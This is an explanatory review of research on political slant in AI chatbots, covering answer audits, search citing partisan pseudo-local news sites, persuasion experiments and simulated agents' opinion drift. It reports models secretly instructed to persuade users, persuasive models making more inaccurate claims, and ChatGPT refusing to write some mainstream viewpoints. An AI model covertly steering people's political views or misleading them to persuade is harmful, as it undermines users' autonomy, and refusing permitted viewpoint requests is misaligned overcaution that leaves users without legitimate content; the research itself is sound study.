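Because the answers were anonymous, a company's reputation can't explain the ratings. Republican distrust of technology companies can't explain them either, since many Democrats also saw a left-leaning slant. But an accurate answer can still seem slanted. If a model correctly reports the evidence on climate change, some readers may rate the answer as left-leaning because the left cites that evidence more often.

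### Short answers in America and longer texts in Sweden

The *Washington Post* tested six newer models in June 2026. According to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026), the newspaper sent them political questions without any information about the user and limited answers to 30 words. It then checked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both.

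OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. For example, it supported higher taxes on the wealthy and opposed the death penalty. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 percent of its answers. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave only left-leaning arguments half the time. The percentages are consistent with a set of 30 questions, the number Westwood and colleagues used, so a single answer would change a model's share by about three points.

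Bruinsma and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in Sweden. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) announced their results that October, a month after the Swedish election. They combined 107 proposals, 97 from Swedish voting-advice websites and ten of their own, with 77 writing tasks from IssueBench, such as policy briefs, speeches and social media posts. Six models answered neutral, positive and negative versions of each prompt, producing about 148,000 texts in Swedish.

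Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the texts on the IssueBench scale, and people have not yet finished checking its labels. The table compares the results with the *Post*'s for the five companies that appear in both tests. The second-to-last column counts the issues, out of 107, on which at least half of a model's texts were balanced. The last column counts those on which at least half gave only arguments in favour of the proposal.

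| Model in the *Post*'s test | Answers with only left-leaning arguments | Model in the Swedish test | Mostly balanced | Mostly one-sided support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | GPT Chat Latest | 77 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 |

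The researchers also measured how far each model's position was from those of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties, using a scale from −2 (completely against a proposal) to +2 (completely for it). The centre-left Social Democrats were closest to all six models, at distances of 1.45 to 1.52. But the parties' distances from the models differed little, and none of the differences was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. They conclude that no model clearly favours a party.

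However, a preference would be hard to detect with this test. The voting-advice websites give each party a position of −2, −1, +1 or +2 on every proposal, and never 0. A model that wrote only balanced texts would score 0 throughout, so its distance from any party would be between 1 and 2. It would appear closest to whichever party held the mildest views. The distances for GPT, which mostly wrote balanced texts, ranged from 1.52 to 1.78.

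The "neutral" prompts also contained a proposal, whereas IssueBench's only named a subject. One example is "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which almost requires a supportive essay. No model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals, even though these included both a wealth tax and lower taxes, and leaving NATO. On average, the models other than Grok supported both a third legal gender (+0.83) and the repeal of Sweden's Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), two proposals that normally come from opposite political camps. Much of the one-sided support in the table may therefore reflect the wording of the prompts.

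Differences between the models are more informative, because all six received the same prompts. Grok was more conservative than the others on a third legal gender (−0.46) and on repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+1.92). It also supported requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants (+1.22), while the other five averaged almost zero. It was more supportive of tougher punishments for young offenders than the rest were. The *Post* likewise found that Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, although it leaned left on many other subjects.

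### How both results can be true

Differences between model versions may explain some of the conflict, but not all of it, because both tests included DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. DeepSeek gave only left-leaning arguments in 70 percent of its answers to the *Post*, yet its Swedish texts showed no significant preference for any party.

The tests also scored different things. The *Post* sorted arguments into left and right, while Bruinsma and colleagues sorted texts into for and against. If a model writes one essay in favour of a wealth tax and another in favour of tax cuts, each essay is one-sided, but together they favour neither the left nor the right. DeepSeek often wrote one-sided texts in the Swedish test, where the prompts covered proposals from across the political spectrum.

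Length probably matters too, especially for GPT. A thirty-word limit leaves little room for a second side, while the Swedish test allowed up to 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments) per text. Gemini's answers were nearly all balanced despite the limit. But a model that would mention both sides in an essay may leave one out of a reply of a sentence or two, and GPT usually left out the right-leaning side. If length has this effect, slant could be more common in brief replies, such as a social media post or a game character's line, than in essays. Asking the same models the same questions at several lengths would test this.

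Bruinsma and colleagues note that Sweden is generally further left than the United States on taxation and welfare. A text in favour of public health insurance could therefore seem left-wing to an American and ordinary to a Swede.

Language is a less likely explanation. Notes from Poland (2025) describes a study by Christina Walker and Joan Timoneda in which ChatGPT gave more conservative responses in Polish than in Swedish, with English in between. The study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but if newer models behave the same way, writing in Swedish should have moved the texts to the left, away from the centre.

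A Danish study supports the idea that the task matters. Researchers asked several leading models to take positions on statements from Danish candidate quizzes, and concluded that chatbots are biased and that people should not use them for political advice (University of Copenhagen, 2026). Denmark's politics are fairly similar to Sweden's, but the Danish researchers asked for positions, while the Swedish researchers asked for texts. The comparison is only suggestive because the two studies tested partly different models.

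### Summaries and judgements of news

A summary leaves less room for a model's leaning than an essay does, because the original article supplies the content. In *A Systematic Analysis of Biases in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025) had four models write neutral summaries of centrist news reports on 1,018 political events. They then used software to measure how close each summary was in meaning to two other articles about the same event, one from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet.

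Most summaries were about equally similar to the left-leaning and right-leaning articles. On average, GPT's were slightly closer to the left-leaning ones and Gemini's to the right-leaning ones. This method can miss a single loaded word, and a summary may be closer to one article only because they share details. Still, the results suggest that any slant in summaries is much smaller than in the *Post*'s short answers.

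Users can also ask a chatbot whether an article is biased. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that models correctly identified only 19.2 percent of far-left content and 2.0 percent of far-right content, and often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. If models simply treated their own left-leaning position as the centre, neutral articles would appear right-leaning to them instead. A model's quiz score therefore doesn't reliably predict the direction of its mistakes when it judges news.

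### Refusals and criticism of leaders

A model can also favor one side by refusing requests for content that represents the other. In *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) tested ChatGPT's survey answers, text and images. They found that its values differed from those of the average American. Its text and images also had political leanings, but their strength and direction depended on the theme. ChatGPT repeatedly refused to produce content representing some mainstream viewpoints, citing concerns about misinformation and bias.

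If most of the requests a model refuses are for material from one political side, users get less from that side, even if everything the model does write is fair. This seems to be a minor problem for ordinary writing tasks with newer models. In the Swedish test, the six models refused 0.9 percent of prompts, and DeepSeek had the highest rate at 2.9 percent. That test didn't cover images, for which companies may set stricter rules.

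Models may also be more reluctant to criticise some governments than others. In July 2026, a study by Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, found that leading chatbots were far more willing to criticise democratic leaders than authoritarian ones. Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026) reports fears that chatbots could spread state censorship to other countries.

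State media in the training data could contribute to this difference, as Waight and colleagues' experiments suggest. But journalists in democracies also publish more criticism of their own leaders, so models have more of it to draw on, and companies may tune their models to be cautious about certain governments. These causes cannot be told apart by counting critical answers.

### Sources that look like local news

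When a chatbot searches the web, the sources it finds can add a slant that didn't come from the model. For an audit published in September 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked seven chatbots about American elections. Of the 168 answers it examined, 48.2 percent cited at least one partisan site that resembled a local news outlet. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026).

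NewsGuard sells reliability labels for news sources, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. The figure also counts citations, not slanted answers. But if an answer presents a partisan site as ordinary local news, the reader has little reason to check its account of a candidate.

Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) describes an investigation by NPR, the American public radio network, that shows how such a site can influence an answer. NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and said he had the most detailed published plan. It cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, a site whose 16 stories were all about McCann. The *Beacon* was one of ten sites that each promoted a single Democrat in a competitive race, and ChatGPT cited sites from this group in about half of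 NPR's tests. NPR couldn't find out who ran them.

The answer about McCann doesn't show that the model itself prefers Democrats, because anyone who can get a site into the search results could produce a similar answer favoring a Republican. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reports that Google's products avoided promoting these sites, which suggests that better source filtering can prevent the problem without changing the model.

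Search can also favour sources in one language. Researchers at Karlstad University used five languages, including traditional and simplified Chinese, to ask Microsoft's Copilot about Taiwan's 2024 presidential election. Copilot favoured professional journalism but relied too heavily on English-language sources. A voter in Taiwan could therefore get an account of their own election based largely on foreign coverage.

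Citations are also a poor sign that an answer is accurate. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90 percent of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. That figure combines three problems, so it doesn't show how many answers were slanted. Nearly 36 percent contained at least one factual error. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), the answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain hidden errors.

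## Does slanted text from a model change people's views?

To measure a model's influence, researchers have some people talk to it or write with its help, then compare their views with those of people who did not. In some experiments, the model gets no instruction to take a side. In others, the researchers secretly tell it to favour one side while it helps with a task, or tell it to change the person's mind. Only the first kind tests the leaning that comes from training. The others show how much influence a company, government or campaign could gain by adding an instruction.

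### Ordinary models

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) tested ordinary models on the contest between Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Of the 935 registered American voters in the study, 695 had five exchanges with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo, while a control group of 240 wrote down their thoughts on political questions without a model. The researchers told the models to discuss the candidates' policies but did not ask them to persuade anyone. All three still tended to favour Biden, even when talking to Trump supporters.

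Participants divided 100 points between the candidates before and after the conversation. Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4 among those who talked to a model. Compared with the control group, the increase was 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model. His average rose from 50 to 54.2 among undecided voters and from 8.1 to 10.6 among Trump supporters, and stayed at 93.1 among Biden supporters.

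Potter and colleagues also converted the points into votes, and Biden's lead grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percent. Among 695 participants, that is an increase of 27 votes. A net change of only 14 to 27 people could produce it, because a switch from undecided to Biden adds one vote to the lead and a switch from Trump to Biden adds two. A participant who went from 50 points to 51 counted as a new Biden voter. The vote figures also compare people only with their own earlier answers, so the increase of 1.5 to 2.3 points over the control group is the better estimate.

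It isn't clear how much of this came from slant. Undecided voters moved further when the model's replies favoured Biden more strongly, as one would expect if slant were the cause. But Llama 3, the most pro-Biden model, had the least effect on Trump supporters, some of whom complained about its bias and became firmer in their views. Others said the model had made good points, and a balanced conversation might have moved them too.

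Aldahoul and colleagues ran a more direct test, asking 1,523 Americans whether they supported proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Participants answered each one either after talking to a model for three minutes or without talking to one. The researchers picked models that had given relatively conservative or relatively liberal answers on the proposal's topic. They told some models to argue for their side and others only to stay on topic.

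Models that were not told to argue had no detectable effect on people's views. The estimated shift was 0.2 percentage points away from the model's side. Telling the same models to argue increased the shift toward their side by 10.6 points. The study's headline figure, an average shift of 3.5 points, combines both kinds of conversation, but the effect comes from those in which the model had a side to argue.

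The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Aldahoul and colleagues' result is compatible with a small effect. The upper end of their confidence interval is an odds ratio of 1.17, which would raise a person's chance of supporting a proposal from 50 to 54 percent. An influence of one or two points, like the one in Potter and colleagues' experiment, would fit within that range. Aldahoul and colleagues' main comparison was also between conservative-leaning and liberal-leaning models, so it would miss any influence that all the models had in the same direction. When they compared each group with people who had a balanced conversation or none, they again found no shift, but with a similar margin of error.

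A single short conversation with an ordinary model therefore seems to move people's views by a couple of points at most. Many participants may have cared little about the subject. In 391 of Aldahoul and colleagues' conversations, the participant typed nothing in the three minutes allowed.

### Hidden slant in a writing assistant or adviser

A model can also influence people by suggesting words as they write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue, and a hidden instruction made its suggestions favor either the view that social media is good or the view that it is bad.

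In a survey straight afterwards, 45 percent of those who wrote with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone. Researchers often express such effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers are spread, so that they can compare studies that use different scales. The favourable assistant moved opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19.

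Laziness doesn't fully explain the result. Participants wrote 63 percent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the task wrote posts that leaned towards the assistant's side. Their writing differed from the first sentence onwards, whereas a series of good arguments would have changed it gradually. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people may partly infer what they believe from what they just wrote.

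The assistant was far more one-sided than ordinary models usually are, and 86 percent of its complete sentences supported the assigned view. Most people still didn't notice the slant, and even among those who probably disagreed with the assistant, only 30 percent said its suggestions were not balanced.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave hidden instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which people then used for information and advice. They assigned each of 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, a liberal, conservative or neutral version of the model. In the first task, participants used it to learn about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which conservatives tend to support. Compared with the neutral version, the conservative version made Democrats more favourable to the topics conservatives tend to support, and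 the liberal version made Republicans less favourable to them.

On topics that liberals tend to support, the liberal version had no more effect than the neutral one, which had also moved people in both parties to the left. The neutral model may have caused this shift even though nobody had told it to take a side. But everyone in the experiment talked to a model, so the experiment can't show whether the shift came from the model or from thinking again about an unfamiliar subject.

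Participants then played a mayor dividing money among four services. They submitted a budget, discussed it with the model and submitted a final version. The table shows the average changes, in percentage points of the budget, for people whose model opposed their party.

| Participants | Model | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Conservative | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
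| Republicans | Liberal | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Both groups moved about $8 of every $100 towards the services that the other party tends to favour. These shifts are measured from people's first budgets, but the comparison with the neutral group also showed clear effects. The city was imaginary, and nearly half the participants asked the model for its opinion, so they may have been easier to persuade than they would be on a question they cared about. The three versions of the model used a similar mix of persuasion techniques and differed mainly in emphasis. For example, the conservative version's replies focused more on security.

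### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

These experiments guaranteed that the slanted subject would come up, but in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota could use a chatbot for whatever they liked. They first spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For one group, the researchers secretly told the chatbot to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and one of these groups also had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

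Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, with a confidence interval starting at about zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question about paying everyone $1,500 a month as a ballot measure. Among 1,000 people, hidden persuasion would gain its side about 10 votes, though the true result could be anywhere from a loss of 16 to a gain of 37. The open conversation would gain about 210.

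The main obstacle was getting basic income into the conversation. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the slanted chatbot had seen it mention the subject. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, but 40 percent of the group still never saw a mention.

Low exposure explains only part of the gap. If the effect came entirely from the 60 percent who saw a mention, their average effect would be 0.034 / 0.6, or about 0.06 standard deviations, only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Most of the mentions were brief, and some came weeks before the final survey, whereas the open conversation ended just before participants answered.

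A hidden slant had more effect when people had a reason to discuss the subject. In an earlier part of the experiment, Velez and colleagues told the chatbot to be either positive or balanced about social media, and paid participants to discuss the subject with it. The positive version moved views by 0.17 standard deviations, similar to the effect of Jakesch and colleagues' writing assistant. Three weeks later, the effect was 0.10 standard deviations.

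The basic income result covers a single policy. A model's default leaning is usually weaker than one it is deliberately instructed to show, but it can appear in any political subject a user raises, so its total effect over eight weeks could be larger or smaller than the effect Velez and colleagues measured.

### How far can a model move people when it tries?

Models can persuade people when researchers tell them to. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a percentage scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

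The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, shifted people's views by 11.8 points. A conversation with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 shifted views 41 to 52 percent more than a 200-word message from the same model.

Facts, or statements that looked like facts, seem to account for much of the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. The most persuasive was to give as much information as possible, which shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Each extra checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average, so people who fear personalised propaganda may be worrying about the wrong feature.

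Persuasion doesn't require the largest models. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, then used it to choose among at least 12 replies at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as that of an August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

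The more persuasive models were often less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to emphasise information, 62 percent of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78 percent otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 percent across all their conversations.

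False claims don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make things up, it produced more falsehoods but did not persuade people any better. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* quotes David Rand, one of the researchers: "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." A model pushed to produce many facts may run out of true ones.

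Changing people's preferences between well-known candidates is harder. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested models that openly campaigned for a candidate in American, Canadian and Polish elections (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, December 2025). Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that in the American experiment, which had more than 2,000 participants, about six minutes with a pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris. The shift is modest, but Lin and colleagues describe their effects as larger than those of typical video advertisements.

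The commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* notes that the models were much less persuasive when Lin and colleagues told them not to make factual claims. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the chatbots were less accurate when they supported right-wing positions. A model told to persuade can therefore mislead people more when it argues for one side than for the other, even if its instructions are otherwise the same.

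### Is a change of framing enough?

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents its experiment as a test of framing. In it, 336 Americans discussed defence spending with one of three chatbots. One argued for cuts by appealing to values such as fiscal responsibility, another used similar values to argue for an increase, and the third was neutral. Participants then rated their preferred level of spending again on an eight-point scale.

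Support for spending rose by 0.18 points with the chatbot that favoured an increase, fell by 0.44 with the one that favoured cuts, and fell by 0.25 with the neutral one. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the one that favoured an increase had a clear effect, but the one that favoured cuts did not differ significantly.

Wise and colleagues conclude that framing alone can shift preferences, but they instructed both slanted chatbots to "persuasively convince the user". The experiment therefore tested concealed persuasion and can't show what a change of framing would do without that instruction. It also lost 178 of its 514 original participants, some because they stopped before completing six exchanges. If people who disliked a chatbot's arguments were more likely to leave, the results would overstate its persuasiveness.

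The study also reports that some people moved away from the position of a chatbot whose values clashed with theirs. Of the 35 conservatives who talked to the chatbot slanted toward cuts, 12 ended up wanting more spending, but so did 9 of the 35 who talked to the neutral one. A difference of three people is too small to establish a backfire effect.

### Does it help to know that a model is biased?

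In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested whether warnings of political bias made ChatGPT less persuasive to 2,144 Americans. Each participant held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. They discussed it with ChatGPT, which had instructions to change their mind while staying truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

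Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points, or 28 percent less, with the strongest warning. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4 to 22.1 percent. Warned participants wrote more and argued back more, rather than simply ignoring the model.

The 28 percent may understate how well the warning worked. DiGiuseppe and Robison chose people because they had just agreed with a mistaken statement, and some of them would probably have given a milder answer the second time even without a conversation. If this accounts for 0.2 points of the fall, the warning reduced the model's own effect from 1.00 to 0.66, or by 34 percent, which still leaves most of the effect.

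Fisher and colleagues found no such protection among people who noticed a bias for themselves. About 54 percent of participants with a slanted model recognised that it was biased, and it influenced them about as much as the others. The sample was small, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Timing may also matter, since people warned at the start can question each argument, while someone who works out the bias halfway through has already accepted some of them. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning also told participants that the model was biased against their own party, which gives people a stronger reason to resist than a general remark that models can be biased. In their experiment, the partisan warnings reduced persuasion more than a general one did.

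Warnings also have drawbacks. The model's text in this experiment supported the view that most economists hold, so the warning helped people keep mistaken beliefs. The warning also slightly reduced their trust in chatbots in general. A label that makes users suspicious of everything a model writes would make them less likely to accept accurate corrections as well as slanted claims.

### From paid conversations to everyday use

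In most of these experiments, researchers chose the subject and paid people to discuss it. In everyday use, people choose their own subjects and usually want help with something. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 89.5 percent of users' messages in political conversations were for seeking information, writing or processing documents. Someone asking how to appeal against a tax bill may never see the model's stance on taxes.

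A model's effect on opinion can be much smaller across all its users than in a study, because only some users discuss a given policy with it and the effect can fade. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a million people use a chatbot, that 5 percent of them discuss a particular policy with it in a given month, and that the conversation changes the minds of 2 percent of those who do. That is 1,000 people, or 400 if 40 percent of the effect remains a month later. A result from a study that paid people to talk to a chatbot therefore can't be applied to all of the chatbot's users. Even a small effect could still matter in a close election, though, if many people asked the same model how to vote.

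The figure of 40 percent is realistic for deliberate persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained. Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained after more than a month in the election experiments. A single follow-up can't show whether the remaining effect lasts or keeps shrinking. Potter and colleagues and Aldahoul and colleagues measured views only straight after the conversation, so it is unknown whether any effect of an ordinary model lasts even a week.

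Repeated use could renew an effect before it fades. Velez and colleagues surveyed their participants every week and saw no sign that effects accumulated, but most participants encountered the topic only a few times. People who regularly ask a chatbot about the news might respond differently.

People can also learn from a chatbot, and an experiment that measures only opinions will count any resulting change in their views as influence. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), users of a voting-advice chatbot tended to agree that they understood the political landscape better afterwards, typically rating their agreement 5 out of 7. These gains were self-reported, and people who already liked AI reported larger ones. To separate the effects of learning and slant, an experiment would have to test people's knowledge of both sides' arguments as well as their opinions.

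The experiments also assigned people a model, whereas in practice people can choose their own. In Potter and colleagues' study, Trump supporters who moved towards Biden usually came to like AI more, while those who didn't move or became more pro-Trump came to like it less. The second group might stop using such a model or switch to a conservative one. If many people did this, models would shift the electorate in one direction less than the experiments suggest, but each side would hear more of what it already believes. That could make people more certain of their views without changing how they vote, an effect that couldn't be detected by surveying candidate preference alone.

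## Do simulated agents carry their model's leaning into a group?

In most simulations they do. When researchers give agents political personas and let them talk, the agents tend to move towards the default position of the model that runs them. This drift varies greatly between models, though, and some agents instead exaggerate their assigned politics.

### Where a leaning can enter an agent

The software behind a generative agent calls the model many times a day to summarise memories, make plans, write speech and respond to others. The model's default position can enter at any of these calls, and the software saves much of the output for use in later calls. *Project Sid* (2024), a report by the company Altera on agents in the game Minecraft, describes how a small error can persist this way. When someone asks an agent with no food what it is eating, the model answers "a bagel". That answer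 becomes part of later prompts, so the agent stops looking for food. An agent playing a conservative shopkeeper that once says the rich should pay more tax could likewise keep that view in memory.

In *Social Bots Meet Large Language Model*, Piao, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested several of these entry points separately. They gave each agent only an opinion, on a five-step scale from left to right, and covered nine topics, including abortion and gun control. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B or GLM-4-Flash, with 100 agents at each step of the scale.

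- **Summarising its own views.** When agents reflected on their opinion and the reasons for it, more than half of the neutral ones moved left. About a quarter of the right-leaning ones ended up on the left, while almost no left-leaning ones moved right.
- **Wording a message.** One agent wrote a message to persuade another, which then guessed the writer's opinion. Apart from the two ends of the scale, the guesses were right less than half the time. The fault could lie with the writer or the reader.
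- **Yielding to others.** Agents read a message from someone who already shared their opinion. Neutral and right-leaning agents still moved further from their assigned position than left-leaning ones did.

Piao and colleagues then had the agents hold full conversations. After one conversation about which party to support, 44 percent of neutral agents paired with another neutral agent took a left-leaning position. Nearly all did when the topic was climate change or same-sex marriage. Persuasion is an unlikely explanation, because neither agent had a left-leaning view to argue for.

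These agents had no planning component, so the experiment can't show whether a leaning also affects plans, but such an effect is plausible. In *Project Sid*, the model gives agents new social goals every few seconds, and a model that rarely associates its characters with churches or gun clubs would rarely send them there.

### Partisans who drift towards the middle, or past it

In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had a model write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, including their views on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third kind of agent received only the sentence "You are an American", and its answers represented the model's default position. One agent of each kind then took turns debating a topic. Before the debate and after each full round, every agent rated how serious the problem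 was from 0 to 10. The ratings stayed out of the conversation, so no agent could react to them. The researchers ran each debate 40 times with different characters. Their main results come from a version of GPT-3.5, and two smaller models behaved similarly.

The default agent's ratings barely changed. On guns, racism and climate change, they started near the Democrat's, and the Republican's moved a long way towards them. On illegal immigration, they started between the two partisans' ratings, which both moved towards the middle. The largest changes came in the first round. The partisans' average ratings never crossed the default agent's, as if those ratings limited how far either side would compromise.

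Sycophancy could explain some of this, but the partisans drifted in the same direction when Taubenfeld and colleagues removed the default agent. Simulated Republicans also became more moderate when they talked only to other Republicans, although nobody in the conversation argued for moderation. Democrats showed a similar pattern. People seem to do the reverse. Taubenfeld and colleagues cite an experiment in England in which groups of like-minded Labour or Conservative supporters became more polarised after discussing government policy.

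To test whether the model's leaning caused the drift, Taubenfeld and colleagues changed that leaning but kept the agents' life stories the same. They put 100 political questions to a Republican agent, collected 20 answers to each, and trained Mistral 7B on these 2,000 answers. This took less than ten minutes on one graphics processor. In new debates, all three agents, including the Democrat, rated climate change as less serious and illegal immigration as more serious than before. Training on a Democrat's answers had the opposite effect. Because the comparison covers whole debates, it doesn't separate any change in the agents' starting views from any change in how they drifted. But it does show that a persona's politics depend on the underlying model as well as the persona's text.

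Stronger training shifted the leaning further. The default agent's final rating of racism as a problem fell from 8.4 to between 5.1 and 1.9, depending on how many parameters the researchers allowed to change. The version that changed the most parameters also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 59.0 to 48.6 percent. Adding a stage that taught the model to prefer Republican answers over Democratic ones lowered the racism rating to 0.4 and left the knowledge score at 57.0 percent.

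### A worked example of drift

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how a weak pull adds up. Put opinions on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right). A persona starts at +0.8, its model's default position is −0.3, and each round of conversation closes 10 percent of the remaining gap. The gap is 1.1 at first, so after t rounds the persona stands at

−0.3 + 1.1 × 0.9^t

That gives +0.69 after one round, +0.35 after five and about +0.08 after ten. The persona crosses to the left in the thirteenth round. The steps get smaller as the gap narrows, which fits Taubenfeld and colleagues' finding that most of the change came early.

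If the example also includes a left-wing persona that starts at −0.8 with the same 10 percent pull, that persona reaches −0.47 after ten rounds. It has moved 0.33, while the right-wing persona has moved 0.72, and the average of the two has gone from 0 to −0.20. The right-wing persona moved more than twice as far only because it started further from the default, so a larger drift among Republican agents doesn't prove that a model treats Republicans differently.

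Developers can also slow or stop the drift by reminding the model of its persona. Suppose each reminder closes 20 percent of the gap back to +0.8, while the default still closes 10 percent of the gap to −0.3. The persona then settles where the two pulls cancel:

0.2 × (0.8 − x) = 0.1 × (x + 0.3), so x = 0.43

It stays on the right indefinitely, but at about half its original strength. The calculation leaves out the influence of other speakers, which can matter more than the default.

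### Agents that overstate their side

*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) repeated this kind of debate with more specific questions, such as whether gun ownership laws should be stricter. The study used five models, mainly Llama 3.2, and had a separate model score what the agents said instead of using the agents' own ratings. Republican agents again tended to move towards the neutral agent, which was usually closer to the Democrat.

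Two agents from the same party did not become more extreme when they debated alone. But when a neutral agent joined them, two Republicans hardened their views on illegal immigration, and two Democrats hardened theirs on gun violence and abortion. These were three of the eight combinations of party and topic, with ten debates for each. A likely explanation is that the partisans had instructions to win over the neutral agent. Without a neutral agent, they had nobody to persuade, and one of the two Republicans typically dropped its persona and argued against the other.

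Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues' *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) compared agents with the real people they imitated and found much stronger exaggeration. The researchers had six models reply to the same posts as 1,186 users who had discussed the 2024 American election on X. One version of the test gave the model only a score for the user's political leaning, while the other gave it the user's name, biography and 30 past posts.

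Simulated users were only weakly partisan when the model was given the score alone. DeepSeek's replies on behalf of Republican users supported the Republican side about 45 percent of the time. Adding the past posts raised this to 95 percent, but the share of neutral replies on behalf of neutral users fell from 71 to 13 percent, so the extra detail also made neutral users appear partisan.

The agents overused partisan symbols too. Only about 4 percent of the real users' replies contained a hashtag, and about 13 percent contained an emoji. DeepSeek's posts used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as real ones did, and hashtags such as #MAGA up to 10 to 15 times as often. Some models, especially Google's, also wrote more toxic replies than the real users did. Nudo and colleagues found that the models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones.

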